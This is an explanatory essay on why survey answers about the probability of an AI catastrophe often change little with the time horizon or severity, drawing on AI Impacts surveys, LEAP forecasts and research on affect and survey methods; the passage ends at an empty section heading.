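# Why survey estimates of AI catastrophe can stay flat without worry: low effort, innumeracy, rounding and misreading

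## Flat answers and the case for reading them as worry

Surveys on the dangers of artificial intelligence often ask for the probability that AI will cause a stated harm by a stated date. The respondents may be AI researchers, practised forecasters or members of the public. The harm can be an accident with 50 deaths or the extinction of humanity, and the date can be ten years away or a hundred. Some people give nearly the same probability whichever version they get. A flat, or insensitive, answer is a probability that changes little or not at all with the severity of the harm or with the time horizon (the period within which the event has to happen to count).

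Take a respondent who gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within 10 years, and also a 10% chance that it does so within 100 years. The longer period contains the shorter one and adds ninety years of exposure. How far apart the two answers ought to be depends on how the respondent spreads the danger over time. The simplest assumption is a constant risk *h* in every year that humanity reaches. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the chance that the catastrophe happens somewhere along the way is

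P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the risk is 10% over a century, the constant annual risk *h* is about 0.105%. If the risk is 10% over a decade, *h* is about ten times as high, at 1.05%, and the risk over a century is about 65%.

| Time horizon | Constant risk that gives 10% over 100 years | Constant risk that gives 10% over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 50 years | 5.1% | 41% |
| 100 years | 10% | 65% |

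So if the risk is constant, one of the two answers is off by a factor of six to ten. A flat pair can also be coherent, for instance if the respondent thinks that nearly all of the danger falls in the next few years and that humanity will be safe if it survives them.

The probability of extinction can't be higher than the probability of a lesser harm, because an event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity and at least 50 people. Respondents can decide how much lower it should be. But giving the same probability to 50 deaths and to extinction implies that any AI accident that kills 50 people would go on to kill everyone, which is hard to defend.

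### The argument from flatness to worry

Psychologists use the word affect for a quick feeling of good or bad attached to a subject. Worry is one form of it. On the affect reading of flat answers, the respondent with the two 10%s has put a feeling about AI into the notation of probability. As an argument it goes like this:

1. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe should fall as the harm in the question gets worse, and rise as the period gets longer.
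2. A feeling about AI need not do either, because the subject is AI in every version of the question.
3. People's answers hardly move.
4. So the answers report a feeling and not an estimate.

In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) describe how feelings stand in for risk estimates, which they call the affect heuristic. People attach good and bad feelings to the images in their minds and consult those feelings when a judgment is hard, because doing so is quicker than weighing reasons. Slovic and colleagues say explicitly that affect can serve as a cue for judging probability.

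Their most telling evidence comes from members of the British Toxicological Society, who gave each of 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, a quick rating from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to take notice. All 30 risks should have been rated low at that dose, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists saw more risk in the chemicals they felt worse about, with a median correlation of −0.50 between feeling and risk. They did so even though they were experts and had been told how small the exposure was. However, they were rating a "degree of risk", which is less precise than the probability of a defined event by a defined date and so leaves more room for feelings to affect the answer.

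Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that feelings about a risk can stay flat as its probability changes because they depend on mental images. Winning the lottery looks the same in the imagination at odds of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 10 million, so it evokes the same emotion. In experiments they review, people sat through a countdown to a possible electric shock while researchers recorded heart rate and skin conductance. The stated probability of the shock made no difference to arousal unless it was zero. They suggest that worry may be all-or-none, depending mostly on whether harm is possible rather than on how likely it is.

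In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) applied this idea to law. He argues that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and give too little weight to its likelihood, so they demand regulation of dangers that are very unlikely to materialise. His clearest evidence is an experiment on how much people would pay to avoid an electric shock.

In the shock experiments, researchers stated the probability and measured the feeling or the payment, whereas respondents to an AI survey are told the harm and the period and estimate the probability themselves. Even if worry does not respond to a stated probability, it does not follow that people base their own estimates on worry. The affect heuristic supplies that link, so the affect reading depends much more on Slovic and colleagues than on Sunstein.

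Worry is also less flat than it would have to be to explain flat answers. Loewenstein and colleagues report that bigger expected shocks produced more arousal, and that fear grows as a threat gets closer. In one experiment they cite, people who expected a shock in 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than people who expected it in 3 or 6. Someone who turned fear directly into percentages might therefore give a higher number to extinction than to 50 deaths, and to the next decade than to the next century. Their estimates would tilt in the wrong direction instead of staying flat.

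A defender of the affect reading could reply that the feeling may concern AI in general and have formed long before the survey. Feelings also level off as the numbers grow. Slovic and colleagues note that the difference between no deaths and one death moves people more than the difference between 500 and 600. This reply seems fair, but it changes the claim, because the respondent would then be reporting a settled attitude to AI, which "worry" about extinction describes only loosely.

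People sometimes infer a probability from other people's concern without feeling much worry themselves. In October 2005, before a meeting on avian flu, researchers asked two groups for the probability that the virus would start to spread efficiently between humans within three years. Public health experts mostly said around 10%. Technology experts, laypeople on this subject, gave higher figures. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the more likely explanation is that the technologists had seen how concerned the specialists were and assumed a high probability to match. This is a guess about their reasoning, but a plausible one, and a calm person could make the same inference. The article also points out that a 10% chance was plenty of reason for concern given an expected fatality rate of 15% among the infected, so worry can result from an estimate as well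 as substitute for one.

### The premise the argument needs

Even if the affect reading is right that feelings produce flat answers, and the survey answers are flat, it doesn't follow that those answers come from feelings. That conclusion also requires that little else produces flat answers.

How strongly a flat answer suggests that someone is reporting a feeling depends on how often people who attempt an estimate also answer flatly. As an invented example, suppose half of a survey's respondents report a feeling and half attempt an estimate, and 80% of those reporting a feeling answer flatly. If only 10% of the estimators answer flatly, 89% of flat answers come from people reporting a feeling. If 60% of the estimators do, that share falls to 57%, barely above the original 50%, though the flat answers look identical in both cases.

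Sunstein's essay is about emotion, but he concedes that people are relatively insensitive to differences between low probabilities whether or not emotions are involved. He cites a study in which the average amount people would pay for insurance did not vary among risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Perhaps people treat all three as "low, but not zero" and see no use in finer distinctions. Most of us have no experience that would teach us the difference.

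Forecasters can show the same weakness in the probabilities they produce themselves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call one version temporal-scope insensitivity. Their example is a forecaster whose probability of war in the next three years is lower than their separate forecasts for years one, two and three imply. They connect the pattern with support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people judge the description of an event, so they give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. This explanation doesn't require the forecaster to be worried about war. Karger and colleagues propose practice in simulated worlds as a remedy.

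### Four steps from a question to a number

Knowing what a respondent has to do helps identify the other sources of flatness. The standard description goes back to the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau, who divides the work into four steps in his contribution to *Background Papers* (Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues): understand the question, recall what bears on it, make a judgment, and report an answer. People can skip steps or take them out of order, and some have chosen an answer before the interviewer finishes speaking. Errors can occur at each step. For example, when asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some people count back fourteen days and others take it to mean this calendar week and the one before.

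If people can misunderstand "the past two weeks", they can also misunderstand "within the next 100 years". A respondent may notice "AI" and "extinction", miss the time frame, and answer whether AI could ever end humanity. That person would then give the same answer to the ten-year and hundred-year versions of the question.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, argue that people who answer attitude questions retrieve only a sample of their beliefs and feelings, weighted toward whatever comes to mind most easily. Someone with a settled opinion may retrieve that opinion instead. Many people who follow the AI debate have a personal "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, often with no date or death toll attached. A person who retrieves "10%" will give that answer for any time horizon. Because people retrieve feelings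 as well as beliefs, this account also leaves room for reading flat answers as worry.

At the judgment stage, the respondent has to turn beliefs into a probability for this harm and this period. That requires something like the constant-risk calculation above, done mentally and with small numbers. Innumeracy, which means difficulty in understanding, converting or combining numbers, can flatten an answer here even when the respondent has read the question carefully. Affect is a competing explanation, since respondents who can't do the calculation can answer from feeling instead.

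**Reporting.** The respondent still has to turn a private judgment into an answer. Someone whose two estimates are 8% and 12% may write 10% both times. Survey researchers call the resulting pile-up on round numbers heaping. Someone with no idea may write 50% to mean "I don't know". Tourangeau and Rasinski add that people edit their answers for consistency with earlier ones, which could keep a second probability close to the first. An unsure person may also drift toward a default value, partly while judging and partly while reporting. This drift is called attenuation because it makes the answer depend less on the facts in the question.

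Low effort can affect any of the four steps. A respondent who wants to finish can do them all carelessly, or skip recall and judgment and write down something acceptable. This is satisficing, and in a long list of similar questions it can become straightlining, which is giving the same answer to every question. Tourangeau and Rasinski already expected superficial processing in surveys, where interest is low and time is short. Three decades later, in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged the four-step model still productive but counted satisficing among its useful supplements, because the original had neglected motivation.

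The cause of flat answers matters in practice because clearer wording might correct a misreading but do nothing for someone who rounds 8% and 12% to the same number.

### Two ways of comparing answers

Researchers can test for flatness by asking each respondent both versions of a question (a within-person comparison) or by randomly assigning each respondent to one version (a between-group comparison). The two designs can produce different results, and neither is strictly better.

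In a between-group comparison, each respondent sees only "10 years" or "100 years". Sunstein treats this as a problem of evaluability, in which a quantity that means little in isolation has little effect on the answer. The insurance study had this design. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is a greater risk than 1 in a million, but nobody in that study had to compare the two. So if two groups give the same average answer, it doesn't follow that any individual would fail to distinguish 10 years from 100.

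When the same respondents consider different levels of risk, they can see the contrast, so flat answers are harder to excuse, but they still occur. In one study that Sunstein cites, more than 40% of respondents would pay no more for a safety improvement when the probability of a fatal accident varied widely. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. But asking twice also changes what the survey measures, because some respondents will take the second question as a hint that their number should change, while others will repeat their first answer out of consistency or fatigue.

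The choice of average also matters. Suppose five people answer the ten-year question with 1, 5, 10, 10 and 20%, and the hundred-year question, in the same order, with 1, 5, 10, 40 and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 10% both times, but the mean rises from 9.2% to 27.2%. Reporting only the median would make the answers look flat, even though two of the five people gave estimates four times as high for the longer period.

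The mean can also stay flat while the median moves. If one group answers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 91%, and another, asked about a longer period, answers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50%, both means are 20% but the median rises from 2% to 15%. A single alarmed or careless respondent in the short-horizon group is enough to hide the change in the mean. This can easily happen with probabilities of rare events, because most answers are near zero and a few are very high. Medians can hide changes too when many people give the same answer. If a large block of people say 10%, the median can stay there while many of the other answers shift. Within-person data let a researcher count how many people gave the same answer twice, which is impossible with between-group data because each person answers only once.

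## How flat the AI estimates are

The flattest estimates of AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Members of forecasting panels, who give a probability for each of several dates, have given estimates that rise steeply for later dates. An explanation of the flat survey answers has to be consistent with the panels' rising estimates too.

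### Researchers who each saw one question

The 2023 round is the best documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 15% of those contacted took part.

Near the end of the survey, the researchers gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random, so any comparison among the versions is between different groups of people. In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances" and there was no deadline. In the loss-of-control version, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline. The hundred-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

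Everyone also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
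|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, hundred-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The hundred-year deadline made no difference to the median. Whether it should have depends on how much of the danger researchers place after 2123. The constant-risk formula can't settle this, because any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain over an unlimited period. The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Someone who expects the danger to come with HLMI, and to strike or pass within a few decades, would place most of it before 2123 and would be correct to give nearly the same answer with or without the deadline.

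The means fit that view. The hundred-year mean is 89% of the general one, so about a ninth of the estimated risk would come after the first hundred years. The two means differ by 1.8 percentage points, and given the spread of the answers, the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about 4 points.

When the question concerned occupations instead of tasks, researchers gave full automation an even chance by 2116, almost seventy years after their date for HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why. A researcher who expected the danger around the later date should have given a clearly lower probability with the deadline than without it. The two 5% medians are therefore weak evidence that people were insensitive to the deadline, but they don't show that people took it in either.

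The loss-of-control estimates do differ from the general ones, but in the wrong direction. Extinction because humans can't control AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the general case. Yet its median estimate was twice as high and its mean 3.2 points higher, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. The 2022 survey had the same reversal in much smaller groups, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control. Support theory would predict something like this, because the longer wording suggests how things could go wrong. Worry would also produce it, since "inability to control" is the more frightening phrase.

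On the "extremely bad" question the median was 5%, the same as on the general extinction question, but the mean was little more than half as high. If anything, the mean should have been higher, because the category is wider and respondents assume that HLMI exists. The format may be responsible, since people who must divide 100% among good and bad outcomes can raise one only by lowering another. Between 2022 and 2023 the median on this question stayed at 5%, even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

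Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, treats the similar medians as reassuring in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methodology. If the median is 5% for the next hundred years and at least 5% for all time, the finding that researchers see a risk of 5% or more doesn't depend on one phrase. That is a sound argument for a lower bound, but researchers who ignored the phrases that differ would also have given similar answers, so the agreement can't show that they read them.

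Grace also looked at researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median across the extinction questions was also 5%. This is some evidence against the affect reading, since people who have thought little about a danger probably haven't worried about it much, although the question itself could still have alarmed them.

### A median that doubled

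AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The analysis included 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On the general extinction question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or lower and another quarter answered 25% or higher.

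The doubling looks less dramatic given that a small shift in opinion can double a median when answers cluster on round numbers. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents had given at least 10%. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%.

The pooled mean was 18.2%, almost identical to the mean for the general version, so the other two versions together averaged about the same as the general one. This does not show that the wording made no difference. In 2023, the other two versions together averaged 16.9%, close to the general version's 16.2%, even though the loss-of-control mean was five points above the hundred-year mean.

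### Forecasts that rise with the date

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer a new set of forecasting questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and policy. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also take part.

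In the ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel gave probabilities for a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Bloomberg published the medians that assume no particular rate of progress, in an article that insider.gr carried in Greek.

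The institute had used the same death threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and are useful here only as history.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2100 figure divided by 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 25 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10 |
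| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 17 |
| LEAP superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | 24 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 34 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 213 |

From mid-2026, the end of 2100 is about 17 times as far away as the end of 2030. If the risk per year were small and constant, the probability by 2100 would therefore be roughly 17 times the probability by 2030, and the LEAP experts' median without a scenario rises by a factor of 17. A constant risk that reaches 5% by 2100 gives 0.31% by 2030 and 1.7% by 2050, and the experts' medians for those dates were 0.3% and 2%.

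Some of that agreement must be luck, because people need not think the risk from AI is constant, and the medians for three dates need not match any one person's view. But the departures from a constant risk also make sense. The figure rises by a factor of only 10 under rapid progress, as it should if much of the danger comes early, and by a factor of 25 under slow progress.

In the 2022 tournament, the far date was about nine times as distant as the near one, and both groups' figures for AI rose far more than that. The superforecasters' figures for a nuclear catastrophe of the same size rose less steeply, from 0.5% by 2030 to 4% by 2100. That is a factor of 8, close to what a constant risk would give. A belief that AI in 2022 was still too weak to kill on that scale would explain the difference between the two curves, but a general dread of catastrophe would not.

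Superforecasters' estimates have since changed in a way that fits this belief. Their median for 2030 was ten times as high in 2026 as in 2022, although only about half as much time remained. Their median for 2100 hardly changed.

The institute's post includes no median public estimate for this catastrophe at any date, so it leaves out the group a reader might most suspect of giving flat answers.

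### From 50 deaths to extinction

LEAP's members also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the medians without a scenario were 2% among experts and 0.88% among superforecasters. The experts' median for the smaller disaster was thus 31 times their median for the larger one, and the superforecasters' was about 80 times theirs. The damage clause accounts for some of the difference, because an event can qualify without killing anyone. But some forecasters also considered the number of deaths, arguing in their written reasons that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill 10% of the world.

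The experts in the 2022 tournament also gave lower estimates for worse outcomes. Their median for extinction from AI this century was about 3%, compared with 12% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes the 3% figure.

The gap between estimates for milder and worse outcomes is proportionally smaller among people who rate the danger highest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period, the medians were 32% and 1%. The concerned group therefore rated this milder outcome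 1.6 times as probable as an existential catastrophe, while the sceptics rated it about eight times as probable.

The most alarmed people gave the flattest answers, which could support the affect reading. The pattern also follows from a belief many concerned people hold, that the danger is a hostile AI more capable than humanity. Such an AI would have no obvious reason to stop after killing 60% of people. With only 22 participants, neither interpretation deserves much weight.

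The estimates in a large MIT study look even flatter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri and 187 co-authors, reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers in further rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With cost-effective countermeasures, every estimate was lower, but all 24 stayed above 5%, even though the risks range from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. These estimates are means, according to the team's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, so a few very high answers can raise them.

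"Catastrophe" was defined broadly here, as IDM explains, to mean more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Cyber-enabled crime alone could bring losses close to the financial threshold. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, and in LEAP's rapid scenario the experts saw a one-in-four chance that the figure for 2031 would be $93 billion or more. AI would not cause all of those losses, but an expert can consistently give 10% to a catastrophe under the MIT definition and 0.3% to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year.

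The MIT figures are harder to defend when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. LEAP's experts implied a much lower probability for a smaller disaster. They gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 if it ever happens, so their overall probability for that date can't be much above 25%. The gap narrows somewhat because MIT's 24 risks overlap and LEAP's question did not count damage to democracy or privacy. Even so, the MIT experts may well have judged each risk in isolation and given probabilities that are too high when combined, as forecasters can do with the yearly risk of war.

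### The people or the format

None of these medians follows the pattern of a respondent who gives 10% for both a decade and a century, or the same number for 50 deaths and for extinction. The medians that stay flat over time come from researchers who each saw one version of a question about the far future, while those that rise come from panels that gave figures for several dates. The people and the question formats both differ, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters.

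Other answers in the 2023 survey suggest that researchers can give higher probabilities for longer periods. About 300 estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress after HLMI, and their medians were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Questions about technology may stir less feeling than questions about mass death, but the medians from LEAP's experts, many of whom also work on AI, rose steeply for mass death too.

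The format also seems to help people give a part a lower probability than the whole. LEAP's forecasters gave probabilities for a catastrophe from AI and for one from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' medians for 2100 were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause. In the AI Impacts surveys, where each researcher saw only the part or only the whole, the median was higher for the part.

Someone with only a feeling about the risk could still notice three dates in a row and write three rising numbers. That would explain why LEAP's medians rise, but not how much, because 4%, 5% and 6% would have been enough to look consistent. Practice may have contributed, since LEAP's members forecast every month and most survey respondents do not.

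The evidence for the general public is thinner. The public's 35% estimate is for LEAP's smaller disaster, and there is no matching estimate for a worse outcome or a different date. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the format of the probability question shifted college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. This shows that public answers can move with the format, but it is little evidence of whether the same people would give different estimates for ten years and a hundred.

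The medians also don't show how many individuals gave flat answers. Even if four in ten LEAP experts had given the same number for all three dates, the medians could still have risen as long as the rest raised theirs enough.

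## Answering a different question from the one asked

A respondent who misreads the words that differ between two versions of a question in effect answers the same question twice, and even a minority of such respondents can bring the group's two averages much closer together. Suppose that people who notice the deadline give 2% for ten years and 18% for a hundred, while people who miss it answer as if there were no deadline and give 20% for both. If a quarter of respondents miss it, the averages become 6.5% and 18.5%, so a ninefold difference shrinks to less than threefold. If half miss it, the averages are 11% and 19%. The ten-year average is distorted most, because ignoring the deadline changes the answer most when the deadline is near.

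### A deadline in plain type

The hundred-year question in the AI Impacts survey is 27 words long, and the last five are the deadline, "within the next 100 years". In their paper, Grace and colleagues put the phrases that differ between versions in bold, which makes the contrast easy to see, but they note that the survey itself had no bold type. Each respondent saw only one version, with nothing to show that the deadline was the part that mattered.

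Some respondents may have made the opposite mistake and read a deadline into the general version, which has none. A person who finds it hard to think about all of the future may consider only part of it, perhaps this century or their grandchildren's lifetimes. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions named no mechanism for extinction and left unclear what the AI could do and when. People who have to fill in that much for themselves may imagine the same scenario whether or not the question has a deadline.

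Even if some respondents overlooked the time limit in the question, this may have made little difference to the survey's results. The mean estimate was 16.2% without a time limit and 14.4% with a limit of one hundred years. If half of the hundred-year group overlooked the limit and answered like the group without one, the other half must have averaged 12.6%. That half would still have put more than three quarters of the risk within the first hundred years.

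### What respondents count as extinction

AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its extinction questions to include futures in which some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. Katja Grace acknowledges that this wording makes it impossible to tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects the share is low. Some respondents named risks other than extinction in their write-in comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things.

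The question about "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a similar median to the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues thought this might mean that most people had extinction or something equivalent in mind for both. But the medians would also be similar if people took both kinds of question to be about an AI disaster in general. The write-in comments make the second explanation more likely, but they don't settle it, because some outcomes people named were forms of disempowerment that the extinction questions explicitly include.

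A respondent who imagines humanity permanently ruled by machines has understood the question. Journalists may be the ones who misread it, since many headlines in January 2024 shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. A respondent will give the same probability for increasingly severe harms only if they ignore the difference between those harms. For instance, someone who reads both "kills 10% of humanity" and "kills everyone" as simply "AI catastrophe" will give one number for both.

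### Answering as if advanced AI already existed

Even a person who reads every word can lose the effect of the deadline by answering a conditional question. Much of the uncertainty about the next ten years concerns whether dangerously capable AI will exist by then. If the catastrophe would follow soon after such AI arrives, the probability of a catastrophe by a given date is roughly

P(catastrophe by T) = P(dangerous AI by T) × P(catastrophe, given dangerous AI)

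A respondent might think dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance within a hundred, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. They should then put the chance of catastrophe at 1% within ten years and 9% within a hundred. But if the question makes them picture the AI as already there, they will answer 10% both times, because they have left out the chance of it arriving, which is the only part that depends on the deadline.

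People can also ignore a condition that a question imposes, such as the assumption in the "extremely bad" question that HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, should answer 10%. If they overlook the assumption, they will answer 5%, as they would if the question didn't include it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe AI threatens human existence, and that not every researcher accepts that HLMI will be built. In his view, almost any answer to the questions that assume HLMI will be built could support an alarming conclusion.

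His objection applies less well to the extinction questions, which don't require respondents to assume HLMI and which allow an answer of 0%. Presupposing a threat would also tend to raise answers to every version of a question, so it explains high answers better than flat ones. But Dietterich also said that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" and not on careful risk analysis. If respondents understood it that way, they may have reported their worry because they thought that was the question, and the misreading and affect explanations would both be right.

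AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it tested the questions by having people explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer. This is a good way to catch misreadings, but it doesn't catch them all. Based on their experience of this testing, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents took "full automation of labor" to require employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". They also suspect that people misunderstood a question about how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with half the funding, researcher effort or other inputs. More people than they expected answered that it would have made no difference, or that there would have been no progress at all.

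### Likely, serious or plausible

Some people may treat a request for a probability as a request to rate the danger. In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved. Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean the scenario was especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that there is no way to tell which from the answers. Anyone who blends likelihood and seriousness in the same way when asked for a probability could easily give about the same answer for 50 deaths as for extinction, because likelihood falls and seriousness rises as the harm grows. Their answers would rise with the harm if they rated seriousness alone.

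Other respondents may report how plausible they find the case for AI risk, so that "10%" means a one in ten chance that the people who warn about AI are right. That number rates an argument and isn't tied to any time frame. The survey included a question of this type. It described how AI that does nearly all research could speed up its own development, and then asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was 41–60% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A researcher who had just judged that argument might well judge the case for extinction in the same way.

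If people are rating plausibility, they could give higher answers when the question names a cause, since a danger with a stated cause is easier to picture. This may be why the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice the median for the general one.

The wording seems very likely to have mattered, but the difference in means is better evidence of this than the doubled median, which could be due to chance. Across the three extinction questions, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. The loss-of-control version must be the one at 51%, because its median was 10%. If two in a hundred of its respondents had answered below 10% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. The means differed by 3.2 points, and a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups held the same views. In 2022, with only about 150 people in each group,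 the gap was 4.8 points, which chance alone would produce about 8% of the time.

One misreading would produce this reversal. Respondents had to estimate the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction. A hasty reader could take the inability as given and estimate how likely extinction would be after humans had lost control, which is a higher number. If such readers answered 30 points higher than they otherwise would, one respondent in nine would be enough to create the gap in 2023. More vivid wording or more worry could also create it, and the survey can't separate these explanations. But the gap suggests that some respondents noticed the changed words, at least when those words came early in the question and described a danger.

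### A percentage of experts or a percentage chance

Researchers can misread even a question they wrote. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for reality, rather than how likely each scenario was.

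A share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. The critic's example was that a forecast of Joe Biden winning 55% of the vote in the 2020 US election did not mean he had a 55% chance of becoming president. The critic also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree by then on whether it has, so a person should predict close to 100% if they think an eruption is slightly more likely than not, and close to 0% if they think it is slightly less likely.

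The scenarios are less clear-cut than an eruption, so panelists may disagree even in 2030. If *p* is an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would then choose "rapid", and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if progress turned out slower, the average share the expert should expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Two experts can both predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" even though one thinks rapid progress three times as likely as the other does. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 30% chance and expects shares of 70% and 3%.

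By the same formula, a question about other people's opinions can flatten answers even when everyone reads it correctly. For the expert with shares of 80% and 17%, a ten-point rise in the probability of rapid progress raises the expected share by only about six points. An expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would have raised their answer by the full ten points.

One of the report's authors replied that asking experts to predict their peers' judgments makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The author still thought the results could be presented as probabilities if the report added that they referred to the best-matching scenario. But the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the wording by 2 December 2025, and the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. One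 superforecaster who had answered the question admitted that they had also misread it.

The mistake affected one question and did not affect LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, which are probabilities. But if forecasting specialists can confuse a share with a probability in their own report, survey respondents who see a long question once can surely do the same.

### Rain and lakes

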